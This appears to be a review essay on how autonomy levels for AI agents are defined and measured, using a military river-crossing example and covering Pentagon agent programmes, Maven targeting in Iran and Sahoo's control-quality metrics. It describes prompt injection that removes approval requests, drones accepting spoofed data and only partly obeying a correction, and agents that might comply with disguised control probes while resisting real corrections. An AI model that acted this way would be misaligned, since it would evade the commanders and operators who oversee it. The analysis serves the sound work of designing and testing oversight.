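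An observer has less power than a supervisor on the loop in the usual sense. The supervisor can cancel one action and let the rest continue, but Feng and colleagues' observer can only shut down the whole agent. Later versions define level 5 differently. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the five levels to sort companies' agents by risk, describes a level 5 user as able only to monitor. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, adapt the same levels for public authorities and let the level 5 supervisor intervene. A "level 5" system could therefore have an off switch, no switch or a full set of controls, depending on which version is used.

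### Autonomy as a design decision

The model, tools and computer are the same at all five levels of the example, so Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. Developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let a weak one run unsupervised on simple, well-defined work. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency in this sense depends on the tools an agent has. An agent that can only call a calculator, but does so all day without supervision, has high autonomy and low agency.

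Other scales include capability when grading autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that Morris and colleagues' autonomy levels rise with the generality of the AI system, and that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses a scale by Mirsky, in which level 3 requires an agent to recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand over to a person. The paper places the agents it studied at level 2. They could send email and manage files by themselves, but they could not reliably tell when to defer.

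That finding makes a clean separation difficult. A level 4 agent has to identify which actions are consequential enough to need approval, and Feng and colleagues concede that this may be hard to do reliably. If the agent fails to recognise a consequential action, it will carry it out without requesting approval, and the user will no longer be the approver of that action, whatever the designer intended.

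Safin and Balta distinguish two kinds of pause, and the distinction can show where the separation holds. A checkpoint occurs at a set step, regardless of the agent's output or confidence. An escalation occurs when the agent judges that it can't or shouldn't continue. If the river-crossing software always stops before it sends a warning order, that stop is a design decision, and a weaker model would stop there too. If the model decides when to stop, the officer's role depends on the model's judgement.

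### Certificates and tests

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government institute, a non-profit or a company, issue autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. To obtain one, a developer would submit the agent with an autonomy case, which sets out evidence that the agent stays at or below the claimed level. The certifier would run its own private tests, then issue the certificate or ask for changes. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent.

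A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it. For example, adding a map service to the river-crossing system in May would require the developer to renew a certificate from January. Memory is a harder case because it isn't among the example specifications, but Dabas and colleagues found that stored memories could change tool settings, including whether a tool waited for approval.

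To find an agent's level, Feng and colleagues suggest an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen threshold, the tester repeats the tasks with the kind of help an approver would give, then a consultant's help, and so on. If $s_\ell$ is the success rate with the help typical of level $\ell$, and $T$ is the threshold, the grade is

$$L = \max\{\ell : s_\ell \geq T\}$$

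Suppose the river-crossing system gives an acceptable answer 70% of the time alone, 78% with approvals and 93% when it can consult an officer. The same software is a level 3 system if the threshold is 90% and a level 4 system if it is 75%. The grade also depends on capability as well as design, so a weak agent that never asks for human input would fail the first round and receive a lower grade than its design warrants. Feng and colleagues present both the certificates and the evaluation as early proposals.

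Their definition of a user also creates a difficulty, because a user is whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. When the orchestrator hands the terrain search to a subagent, the orchestrator is the subagent's user. The subagent could therefore hold a valid level 3 certificate because it always confirms which map to use, even if it only ever confirms this with other software.

### Measuring the program instead of the user

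*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades agents by how much control the model has over the program. At the lowest level, the model produces text and has no effect on what the program does next. At the second level, it chooses between two paths that a programmer wrote. At the third, it picks a tool and the inputs for it. At the fourth, a multi-step agent also decides whether to continue and which function to run next, although people still determine which functions exist. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code.

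On this scale, the river-crossing orchestrator is a multi-step agent while it uses the tools on its list. If it writes and runs a short script to estimate soft ground from rainfall, it becomes fully autonomous, even though it still can't send an order until the officer agrees. Feng and colleagues, who grade by the user's role, would call the officer an approver in both cases. Mitchell and colleagues' scale distinguishes the two cases but has no grade for whether a person must approve the agent's actions, so a "fully autonomous" agent may still need approval.

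Researchers can also grade an agent by reading its code, which avoids the cost and danger of running it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) tests this method on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. Three researchers graded each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. Two concern its possible impact: the actions it can take and the environment it can reach. The other three concern oversight: how flexibly its agents interact, whether they consult a person, and what a user can see.

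Eight of the ten applications received the highest grade for actions, meaning they could run arbitrary code, and seven received the highest grade for never consulting the user. The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was lower on what the user could see (0.47) and on the actions available (0.30), partly because developers can add their own tools, which are hard to trace. Ten applications are too few to draw many conclusions about agents in general.

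Human involvement is hard to grade when an application has several agents. Dream Team and GraphRAG each have one subagent that consults a person and others that work without one, yet the raters' consensus gave GraphRAG the lowest autonomy grade on this attribute and Dream Team the highest. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that an application can have a person in the loop and still have complex and opaque interactions among its other agents.

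Scales from 2026 mostly grade what an organisation permits an agent to do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) has levels A1 to A5 and expects most real applications to stay between A1 and A3. At A3, an agent carries out several steps while people supervise it and can interrupt or reverse its work. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses A0 to A4. Its A3 agent carries out consequential actions autonomously within set bounds, and its A4 agent may also delegate bounded authority to subordinates, as an orchestrator does. A contract that asked for "an A3 system" could therefore mean A3 on either scale. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) builds another five levels from four kinds of authority and matches them to ranges on the 1978 scale.

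### Grading the river-crossing system

Suppose the system works through its six subtasks, stops for the officer to choose an option, and leaves the staff to write and send the orders. The table grades this system by function, following Parasuraman and colleagues, and by the officer's role, following Feng and colleagues.

| Part of the job | Function | Degree of automation | Officer's role |
|---|---|---|---|
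| Define the area and the units that count | None fits well | High | Observer at most |
| Fetch positions, terrain and weather | Acquiring information | High | Observer at most |
| Compute travel times and rank threats | Analysing information | High | Observer at most |
| Draft options and choose one | Selecting a decision | Medium: the system narrows, the officer chooses | Approver |
| Send orders | Carrying out | Low | Outside the system |

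The officer is an observer "at most" because an observer needs a log to read and a switch to stop the system. An officer who is shown only the finished list cannot see the system's choice of sources.

The label "approver" misdescribes most of the system's work, although a supplier that has to give one level would naturally choose it because the system does stop for approval. Level 5 would be just as misleading for the whole system, because a system that never stops would get the same rating. Averaging the levels doesn't help either, because they are ranks, and the step from 3 to 4 may not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5.

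Grading each part separately is more accurate. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) supports this by arguing that autonomy shows in how a particular task runs and is not a fixed property of an agent. Safin and Balta likewise treat a checkpoint as changing the level of autonomy only at the step where it occurs. An officer reading the table above would know that the approval gate covers the options and nothing before them.

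Grading each subtask on each function is complex. Six subtasks and four functions need 24 entries. If each of the twelve choices can put the officer in any of five roles, the system has 5¹², or about 244 million, possible profiles, and two suppliers' products would be hard to compare. The functions also overlap. Redirecting a drone, for example, acquires information for the request but is also an action the enemy can see.

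A larger problem is that the orchestrator creates its subtasks when the request arrives, so nobody can grade them in advance. A headquarters could instead grade kinds of choice, such as picking an intelligence source or tasking a sensor, and require approval for any kind it hasn't graded. That is probably the most practical fix, but it would give the same grade to Richard and colleagues' two unit reassignments, one of which was trivial while the other exposed the main attack.

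### Reversibility, time, enemies and rank

On most of these scales, a system that drafts a memo would get the same grade as one that moves a company of soldiers, provided that both stop at the same points. Safin and Balta therefore add a second scale, for agency, which runs from reasoning only over supplied text, through read-only access, to making changes that are hard to undo. They stress that reversibility is a property of the action, which a person's approval doesn't change. Their examples come from public administration, where they consider a highly autonomous agent workable if it has read-only access, because it can't alter official records while a supervisor reads its output and watches for exceptions. In war, even observation can have irreversible effects, as with the drone that the enemy saw on the northern road.

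These grading schemes hardly account for time. Level 6 of the 1978 scale includes a limited period for a veto, but the level is the same whether the officer has ten minutes or ten seconds. Approving each of the twelve choices at three minutes apiece would take 36 minutes, which is acceptable at midnight but too long at 05:40 if the enemy could arrive at 06:00. The Defense Science Board's timeline allowed for roles that change during a mission, while a certificate sets one maximum level for the agent and its environment.

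A level also describes how a system behaves when nobody is trying to subvert it. Suppose the model decides which actions are consequential, and an intercepted message includes a claim that drone flights are routine and need no approval. If the model follows this claim, the officer stops receiving requests about drones, though the system's documents still list the officer as an "approver". Feng and colleagues note that agents with more autonomy offer more points of attack, but an agent's resistance to attack does not affect its level.

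Nearly all these scales assume one user, or users with equal authority. The Defense Science Board distinguished users by their span of control, but its concern was the help each of them needed. At the river crossing, the watch officer makes the request, the commander decides whether to block the road, an allied headquarters controls one of the drones, and an intelligence cell decides who may see the intercepts. If the watch officer approves an option that diverts the allied drone, the system counts as having a human in the loop and is rated level 4, even though the watch officer had no authority over the drone.

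## The case for wide delegation with a human making the final decision

Supporters of wide delegation argue that an orchestrator may take over any staff work it does well, provided that a person makes the decision that commits forces. The officer at the river crossing approves one option without approving each of the twelve choices behind it, and supporters see nothing new in that. A human staff also decides which reports to read, which map to use and what speed to assume for a tank crossing a wet field, and the commander never approves those choices one by one.

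### Staff work, data and speed

Commanders have long told subordinates what to achieve and left the method to them, a practice the US military calls mission command. War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* argues that the Pentagon should apply this practice to AI agents, putting them under commanders who learn what each agent can do, give it a purpose and limits, and take responsibility for the risk. Its author has led military cyber missions and, as a hobby, runs dozens of agents that look for cheap computer hardware.

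The second argument for wide delegation is that staffs can't review everything their sensors collect. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of images from one company's satellites. Some drone footage from Iraq and Afghanistan went unwatched. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for AI in intelligence work, says his analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. A rule requiring a person to choose every source would often protect human review that wasn't happening anyway.

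Another argument for wide delegation is that it lets a force plan faster than its enemy. Tadross and Jonker (2026), in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, compare a force with planning agents to a chess player who makes three moves for each of the opponent's. They write for Scale AI, which sells such agents. They argue that American planning has barely changed since Napoleon's general staff of 1803 and produces binders that take two years to write, while a war with China might not allow two days.

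The Pentagon adopted the speed argument as policy in January 2026. Its AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) says that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it. Suppliers must be able to deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release. The strategy treats delays in testing and certification as blockers to remove, and sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law.

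Supporters disagree about when the final decision has to come. In the Pentagon's announcements, it comes at the end, when a commander picks from the options. Tadross and Jonker would move commanders from in the loop to on the loop, because manual review of every piece of data creates what they call a fatal bottleneck. The War on the Rocks essay goes further and calls for agents that keep acting within the commander's intent when they lose contact. If the radio link failed at the river crossing, such an agent would still order a unit to block the road, because the commander had said at dusk that the crossing must hold.

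### What the Pentagon has announced

Agent Network, which the Department of War launched on 25 June 2026, comes closest to the river-crossing system. The department says in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that the network's agents translate findings into options for commanders "within seconds", and that the network does not autonomously select or strike targets. The January strategy had described the project more broadly, from campaign planning to the execution of the kill chain (the sequence from finding a target to striking it). MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reports that the first uses will be military decision-making and predictive targeting.

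How much the commander decides depends on what "select" means. If the agents find forty vehicles and show the commander only the three they rate highest, the software has ruled out thirty-seven before the commander chooses. The announcement allows for that arrangement. The department promised rigorous testing but published no results with the launch, so "within seconds" remains an official claim. Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* reports that an intelligence security official outside the programme was less confident about the department's agents in general and expected governing all of them to be nearly impossible.

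Far more people use agents for paperwork. GenAI.mil, the department's portal for commercial AI models, includes Google's Agent Designer, which builds assistants from staff members' plain-language descriptions. Its uses, all unclassified, include summarising action items and drafting award submissions, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that the portal had deployed over 60,000 agents (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). Williams, in *Pentagon staff embracing vibe coding*, reports more than 100,000 agents and about 25,000 sessions a day, an average of about one session per agent every four days, so many agents probably sit idle. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reported that the department added ChatGPT and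 Grok at the end of August. Google's Gemini had previously been the portal's only model family.

Some of these tools save time, according to their developers. The captain who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force said in November that an agent built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, and that another cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds (MeriTalk, *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*). These figures don't measure accuracy.

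The Pentagon is offering up to $100 million in prizes for technology to direct unmanned vehicles. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) calls for software that turns a commander's speech, text or touch into instructions for the machines. According to the news site Breaking Defense, this could let one servicemember without special training direct a whole group of vehicles, whereas today even one vehicle needs at least one trained operator for most tasks. The later phases of the five-phase contest include finding and engaging targets, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. Several defence officials want generative AI limited to translating commands.

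OpenAI has accepted that limit. *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the bids, that the company's model would translate voice commands and would not operate the swarm, handle weapons or hold targeting authority. Yet a graphic in one bid places OpenAI's software between the operator and the machine, in a section headed "Orchestrator". Translation also involves choices, because a command such as "Watch the northern road" has to be turned into a number of drones, a height and a length of time.

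Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs one of the groups behind the prize, wants the human always to have a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why. An officer who sees three blocking positions and picks one has made the final decision but has not met this condition.

Scale AI's planning agents are further from use, at least as the company describes them. Its Thunderforge project is developing agents that would run thousands of simulations overnight to test a plan's assumptions, then revise the plan as the battlefield changes. In the crossing example, the agents would have tested each blocking position against several enemy routes by the time the officer came in at six. Tadross and Jonker distinguish capabilities that still need research from those ready for a mission, and describe what the agents "will be designed" to do.

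### Which software found the targets in Iran

The largest official claims concern Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Stanley told the subcommittee that two systems had, within weeks, enabled US forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" and had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". The systems were Maven Smart System, the targeting and command software that grew out of Project Maven, and the War Data Platform, which supplies data. Later in the statement, he said the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. He defined neither interval, so the two claims may describe different stages of targeting.

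The target count is consistent with other figures, though most of those also come from the government. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day once the campaign had settled. No similar figures are available to check the speed claim, and the Pentagon and Palantir, which builds Maven Smart System, declined to comment on how the software had performed.

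Most of Project Maven's technology is older than the language models it now uses. The project began in 2017 with computer vision, which finds objects in images. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that drew on more than 2,000 people. Palantir added Anthropic's Claude only in late 2024.

benvanroo gives a step-by-step account in *Measuring the Machines that Kill*. He worked on Project Maven from 2018 to 2020 and discloses that he co-founded a company that sells agent systems to the Pentagon. The table follows his division of the work, which he drew from public sources.

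| Step | Software in place before Claude | What a language model could add |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Computer vision trained on millions of labelled military objects | Names and links taken from documents |
| Locate | Mapping software and signals processing | A little, where reports describe a place in words |
| Filter to lawful targets | Structured workflows for legal review | Comparison of rules, legal opinions and reports about civilians |
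| Prioritise | Optimisation software | Rough rankings when the criteria are unclear |
| Assign a weapon and fire | Fire-control and ballistics software | Effectively nothing |

He guesses that the language model improves the accuracy of decisions by 5% to 8% at best and increases the number of decisions per hour by more. He says the percentages are illustrative. He thinks the gain is largest at the legal filter, where a mistake would also be most lethal.

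Other accounts give Claude a bigger role. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays a Washington Post report whose sources said that Maven with Claude proposed hundreds of targets before the campaign, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. In Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), a scholar and former naval intelligence officer says instead that Maven's algorithms find potential targets and Claude helps planners sort the information and set priorities. benvanroo thinks Claude almost certainly did not do the prioritising. An anonymous official quoted by CSIS attributed a fivefold gain in speed to language models, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. A senior Pentagon official claimed that xAI's Grok was also used, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia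 edildi* (2026).

None of these accounts describes an agent that took a request and ran the whole job. Maven included a tool for building agents, but Agent Network arrived eleven weeks after the White House published its count. Most likely, older software found and located most of the targets, while language models made the results faster to search, sort and write up. Stanley's figures are therefore evidence for Maven but only weak evidence for orchestrators. If a language model starts to plan the work and call the older programs as tools, benvanroo expects it to become much harder to tell whether the model caused an error or prevented one.

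### Army Cyber Command's agents

Army Cyber Command models its AI agents on human staff. Its Task Force Lexington began in April 2026 with agents for a few jobs, such as data engineer and exploitation analyst, and has since mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in October that for each task, staff ask whether to let the agent do it alone or have a person check it, MeriTalk reports. All work still has a human in the loop.

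The agents start with basic permissions, as a new human operator would. They train in an isolated test environment, and people check their work on the Army's network and retrain them before they move to the next task. According to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*, Eubank said that no agent had yet strayed, and he credited the tight limits. This is the commander's own assessment of agents that people were checking closely, so it can't show how they would behave without those checks. The command will have to judge that each time it loosens a limit.

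Supporters' strongest case for speed also comes from cyber defence. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, says Project Griffin began with the prospect of thousands of autonomous attacks at once. He says the Army already has software that detects malicious activity with a success rate of about 90%. Griffin would respond without waiting for someone to reach a keyboard, but within limits set by a human operator, who thereby makes the final decision in advance. If the 90% means that the software catches nine attacks in ten, it doesn't measure how often an agent would act against harmless traffic. Under another project for Army Cyber Command, codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, attack agents "must operate with minimal human oversight", according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks*.

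### Allies and rivals

CSIS reports that some NATO allies use Maven Smart System. The US command in Europe also hosts a platform on which the United States, NATO and the European Union coordinate training and military aid for Ukraine. Stanley told Congress that an "agentic warfighting" project with the same command would follow. The War on the Rocks essay mentions a British officer who also favoured treating software as a subordinate and suggested promoting a robot to corporal, with people under its command.

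Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems, which its forces used in Gaza, also carry out delegated tasks and leave the final decision to a human. A scholar writing for Georgia Tech classifies both as decision support.

American writing about China mostly serves an argument about the United States. Tadross and Jonker warn of Chinese "command brains" that would overwhelm an opponent without AI, a warning that also helps sell their product. The War on the Rocks article instead warns of a Chinese military that is centralising and testing whether AI can replace commanders its leader no longer trusts. It calls for American agents to do the reverse and let small units act alone.

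### Whether deciding faster wins

In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said AI let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". By July he was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that in late November Iran was still striking American forces and few tankers were risking the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

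The campaign doesn't refute the argument for speed, because nobody knows how a slower one would have gone, and a headquarters under missile attack has good reason to want its answer in seconds. Opponents are also using these tools. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reports that Anthropic disclosed that an Iran-linked group had tried to use Claude to target American naval forces. But the campaign shows that a high rate of strikes can coexist with a stalemate, so the number of targets struck is a poor measure of what delegation achieved.

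Commanders can also use the time they save in different ways. Suppose a target takes an analyst 100 minutes, divided as Cukor described, and software cuts data gathering from 97 minutes to 7. The analyst can keep spending 3 minutes on analysis and handle ten times as many targets, or spend 10 minutes on analysis and still handle nearly six times as many. The case for wide delegation is much stronger under the second option. The January strategy encourages the first, because it directs officials to track cycle times and deployment speed every month. Feldstein says operators now have exceedingly little time to review a target.

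### Who draws up the options

If the system offers three blocking positions, the officer is unlikely to order a fourth. Whoever selects the options has already made part of the decision. Richard and colleagues similarly argue that an agent acquires decision rights by choosing its sources.

Supporters can accept this and reply that a human staff has always had the same power. A chief of staff who dislikes the southern route can leave it off the briefing slide. Armies manage that power by training staff officers, testing them in exercises and replacing those who do badly, and they can do the same with software. Software is easier to manage in some respects, because a headquarters can test it far more often than a human staff would tolerate. It can put the river-crossing question to an orchestrator a thousand times with small changes and count how often the orchestrator omits the southern route.

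The comparison is weakest on what a test proves. An officer who can plan a brigade's crossing can presumably read a timetable, but a model that can do a hard task may fail an easy one. The War on the Rocks article cites results from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. The article sensibly concludes that commanders should qualify agents task by task. However, some of an orchestrator's subtasks will be new, so nobody will have qualified it on them.

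Replacing a model also differs from replacing a human subordinate. The Pentagon wants each new model within 30 days of release, and a headquarters that follows this schedule will keep replacing models it has just finished testing. Removing a model can also be slow. When the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic, its officials found that Maven depended on a single supplier whose product they could not quickly replace. A biased model could also shape the options at every headquarters, whereas a biased staff officer affects only one.

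A software subordinate can't be held accountable for its work either. The essay concedes this and concludes that commanders must take responsibility for every authority and every risk, which is a lot to ask of someone who sees only the last step.

The strike on a girls' school in Minab, on the first day of the Iran war, killed between 156 and more than 170 people, depending on the account, most of them children. Klare reports a preliminary finding that American intelligence maps failed to show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school, and that it went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology, and Klare considers AI's role unclear. The Pentagon had not released its inquiry by late November. Supporters of wide delegation can fairly point out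 that people failed to update the map, but a commander who approved that target from a list would have had no sign that anything was wrong, whether a person or a program had compiled it.

benvanroo thinks a language model could make such gaps harder to see. A database shows an empty field, or a date of 2013 beside an entry, while a model may turn the same record into a confident paragraph about a military building. He doesn't know whether this happened at Minab, and he proposes a test: give the model data with entries known to be stale, and count how often it flags them.

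Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, would put effort into checks after a strike as well as before it. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can repeat the error faster. He told O'Connor that the greatest risk depends less on whether a person or a machine decides than on whether anyone checks the answer afterwards. He added that militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask suppliers for them.

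## The case for delegation within tested and measured limits

A ministry that did ask for such features would have to specify what an orchestrator may do and what evidence would show that it had stayed within those limits. Some engineers and policy researchers accept delegation on those terms. Developers build limits into the software, testers measure how well the limits hold, and commanders delegate only as much as the results support. On this view, the officer's final choice is one of several safeguards, all of which need evidence that they work.

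### Restricted subagents and an approval gate

The design that Braga and colleagues published in September 2026 for Brazil's navy, army and air force relies mostly on structural limits. It gives each specialised agent only the tools and data that its role requires, and it requires approval before a recommendation can affect operations or weapons. An administrative agent may gather logistics data freely, an agent that works with live sensor data may only raise alerts and make suggestions, and no agent may carry out an attack.

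Restricting the subagents limits the damage from a mistake without relying on the model's judgement. At the river crossing, the agent that looks up road conditions could read maps and web pages but couldn't redirect a drone, even if a web page contained a hostile instruction to do so. But its summary goes to the orchestrator and might include that instruction. Braga and colleagues cite tests on groups of communicating agents in which attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time when the software lacked adequate safeguards. They would therefore make each agent prove its identity, and would stop text from outside sources from changing how an agent behaves towards trusted ones.

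The gate doesn't cover the choice of a map or a speed table, so the design needs another check on the work behind each recommendation. Braga and colleagues propose testing a future prototype in a simulated joint exercise. They would record how much time it saves, how many recommendations arrive with a complete chain of evidence, how often planted instructions succeed, and how often officers override it. They would also compare its recommendations with those of experts. If the experts name four sound courses of action for the crossing, and the system offers three, two of which are on the experts' list, its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 2/4. Braga and colleagues set no pass marks, so the results would show how the prototype performs but wouldn't settle whether anyone should use it.

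### Six measures of control

Sahoo had already proposed some pass marks in March 2026. He treats control as a quantity that rises and falls during a mission. In his framework, developers build the measuring instruments, procurement agencies set the thresholds, commanders watch the results and regulators audit the whole arrangement. He uses six measures, one for each way of losing control that he identifies.

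The interpretive alignment score comes from a test before deployment. Military operators write the sort of instructions they would really give and record what each one means. A red team, whose members play the enemy, then surrounds the instructions with false reports and spoofed sensor data. Evaluators compare the meaning that the agent acted on with the recorded one. If $d$ is the distance between the two meanings, from 0 for identical to 1 for wholly different, the score over $N$ instructions is

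$$\text{IAS} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d\left(I_i^{\text{intended}}, I_i^{\text{actual}}\right)$$

An average is a poor measure of how well an agent reads instructions because it can hide a serious error. An agent that reads 99 instructions perfectly and completely misreads the hundredth scores 0.99, even if the hundredth was an order to abort. Sahoo's dashboard raises an alert below 0.7, so an agent could completely misread 30 instructions in 100 without triggering it. Sahoo uses the worst case instead of the average elsewhere in the framework, and a buyer could do the same for the few orders that must never go wrong.

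The correction impact ratio compares how much an agent's behaviour changed after a correction with how much the operator wanted it to change:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{\Delta B_{\text{actual}}}{\Delta B_{\text{intended}}}$$

If a drone should move all its sensor time away from a target but moves only 40% of it, the ratio of actual to required change is 0.4. Certification requires a ratio of at least 0.9 for large corrections, such as aborting a mission, and at least 0.6 for moderate ones. But the formula as printed measures the size of each change and ignores its direction. If an officer tells the system to shift a drone five kilometres north and it goes five kilometres south, the ratio is still a perfect 1.

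For beliefs, Sahoo uses the epistemic divergence index (EDI), which is the largest gap between the agent's confidence and the operator's on any key assessment. If the system is 90% sure that the tanks are in the orchard and the officer is 50% sure, the index is at least 0.4. The index measures disagreement, not error. If the officer and the system both trust a track database that missed the tanks' departure, the gap is zero and control looks perfect. If the system then finds fresh imagery that the officer hasn't seen, the gap widens because the system is now right. Sahoo would have the agent flag the disagreement and show its evidence, but defer if the officer explicitly overrules it, unless deferring would breach a built-in safety rule.

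The irreversibility budget limits how far an agent can commit its side before it has to ask again. Each tool call $a$ has a score $\iota(a)$, from 0 for a read-only query to 1 for something like transmitting a weapons release. The agent keeps a running total:

$$I_C(t) = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \iota(a_j)$$

The commander sets a budget, $I_B$, and the agent must pause for fresh authority when the total score of its calls reaches that budget. This helps in cases like the river crossing, where a drone flight, a warning order and a fuel reservation each looked routine. If they scored 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3 and the budget were 0.6, the system would stop after the warning order, before it reserved another unit's fuel. It would also have to display its planned calls and their projected total, so the officer could see in advance that the total would reach 0.9.

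Much depends on how actions are scored. Moving a maintenance unit and moving the unit that protects the main attack may be the same tool call, so if each tool had a fixed score, both moves would get the same one. Sahoo's appendix does say that scoring should consider how many others an action affects and how urgently someone might need to reverse it.

The last two measures are simpler. Synchronisation freshness is the time since an operator last confirmed a summary of what the agent believes and plans. Swarm coherence is the share of agents that answer commands properly and are following their latest confirmed orders. Sahoo converts all six to a scale from 0 to 1 and takes the lowest as the control quality score:

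$$\text{CQS}(t) = \min_{1 \le i \le 6} n_i(t)$$

| Component | Value | Alert below |
|---|---|---|
| $n_1$: interpretation | IAS | 0.7 |
| $n_2$: correction | CIR divided by a target, at most 1 | 0.6 |
| $n_3$: agreement on the facts | 1 − EDI / largest tolerable EDI, at least 0 | 0.6 |
| $n_4$: irreversibility budget left | $1 - I_C/I_B$, at least 0 | 0.3 |
| $n_5$: freshness | 1 − time since last checkpoint / longest time allowed, at least 0 | 0.5 |
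| $n_6$: swarm coherence | Share of agents responsive and following orders | 0.7 |

Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8, operators check the agents more often, and between 0.4 and 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions. Between 0.2 and 0.4, they may do little more than protect themselves and hold position, and below 0.2, they switch to a preset safe behaviour such as returning to base. Software outside the agents enforces these restrictions, so the agents can't plan around them.

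The system also issues control probes, which are small, harmless corrections such as a slight turn of a secondary sensor. They have to look like ordinary commands, or an agent could comply with the probes and resist the corrections that matter.

### Eight drones over a river crossing

Sahoo works through the score on paper with the eight surveillance drones described earlier. Each has an irreversibility budget of 5.0, and together they have 25.0, so they can't all spend their full allowance. He gives these values:

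| Minute | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | $n_3$ | $n_4$ | $n_5$ | $n_6$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| 23 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| 28 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| 33 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| 45 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0.86 |

When three drones accept the enemy's false data at minute 23, $n_3$ drops because the commander has not endorsed their assessment. The commander orders more frequent checkpoints and probes the three drones. At minute 28, one drone only partly applies the correction, the score falls to 0.58, and all eight drones are no longer allowed to take irreversible actions.

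At minute 33, the commander orders a partial belief reset for the drone that did not comply. The software resets its confidence in the disputed assessments to neutral and rebuilds them from sources operators have verified. An audit flags the compromised sensor feed for the whole group. By minute 45, the mission is back to normal, although any score below 0.6 triggers a compulsory review afterwards.

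Taking the minimum of the six values matters because their average at minute 28 is 0.78, which would have left the drones unrestricted. But a minimum reflects only the weakest measure. Sahoo writes that the score captured the compound effect of poor agreement and poor correction, yet it would have been 0.58 even if $n_2$ had been a perfect 1.0.

Some of the values don't follow from the formulas. At minutes 0 and 33, the correction ratios of 0.92 and 0.88 appear unchanged as $n_2$, which implies a target of 1.0. At minute 28, a ratio of 0.4 becomes 0.67, which implies a target of 0.6. With a target of 1.0 throughout, the score at minute 28 would have been 0.40, on the edge of the band where the drones may only hold position. Swarm coherence also stays at 1.0 while one drone in eight is not doing what the commander ordered, although the definition suggests it should be 7/8.

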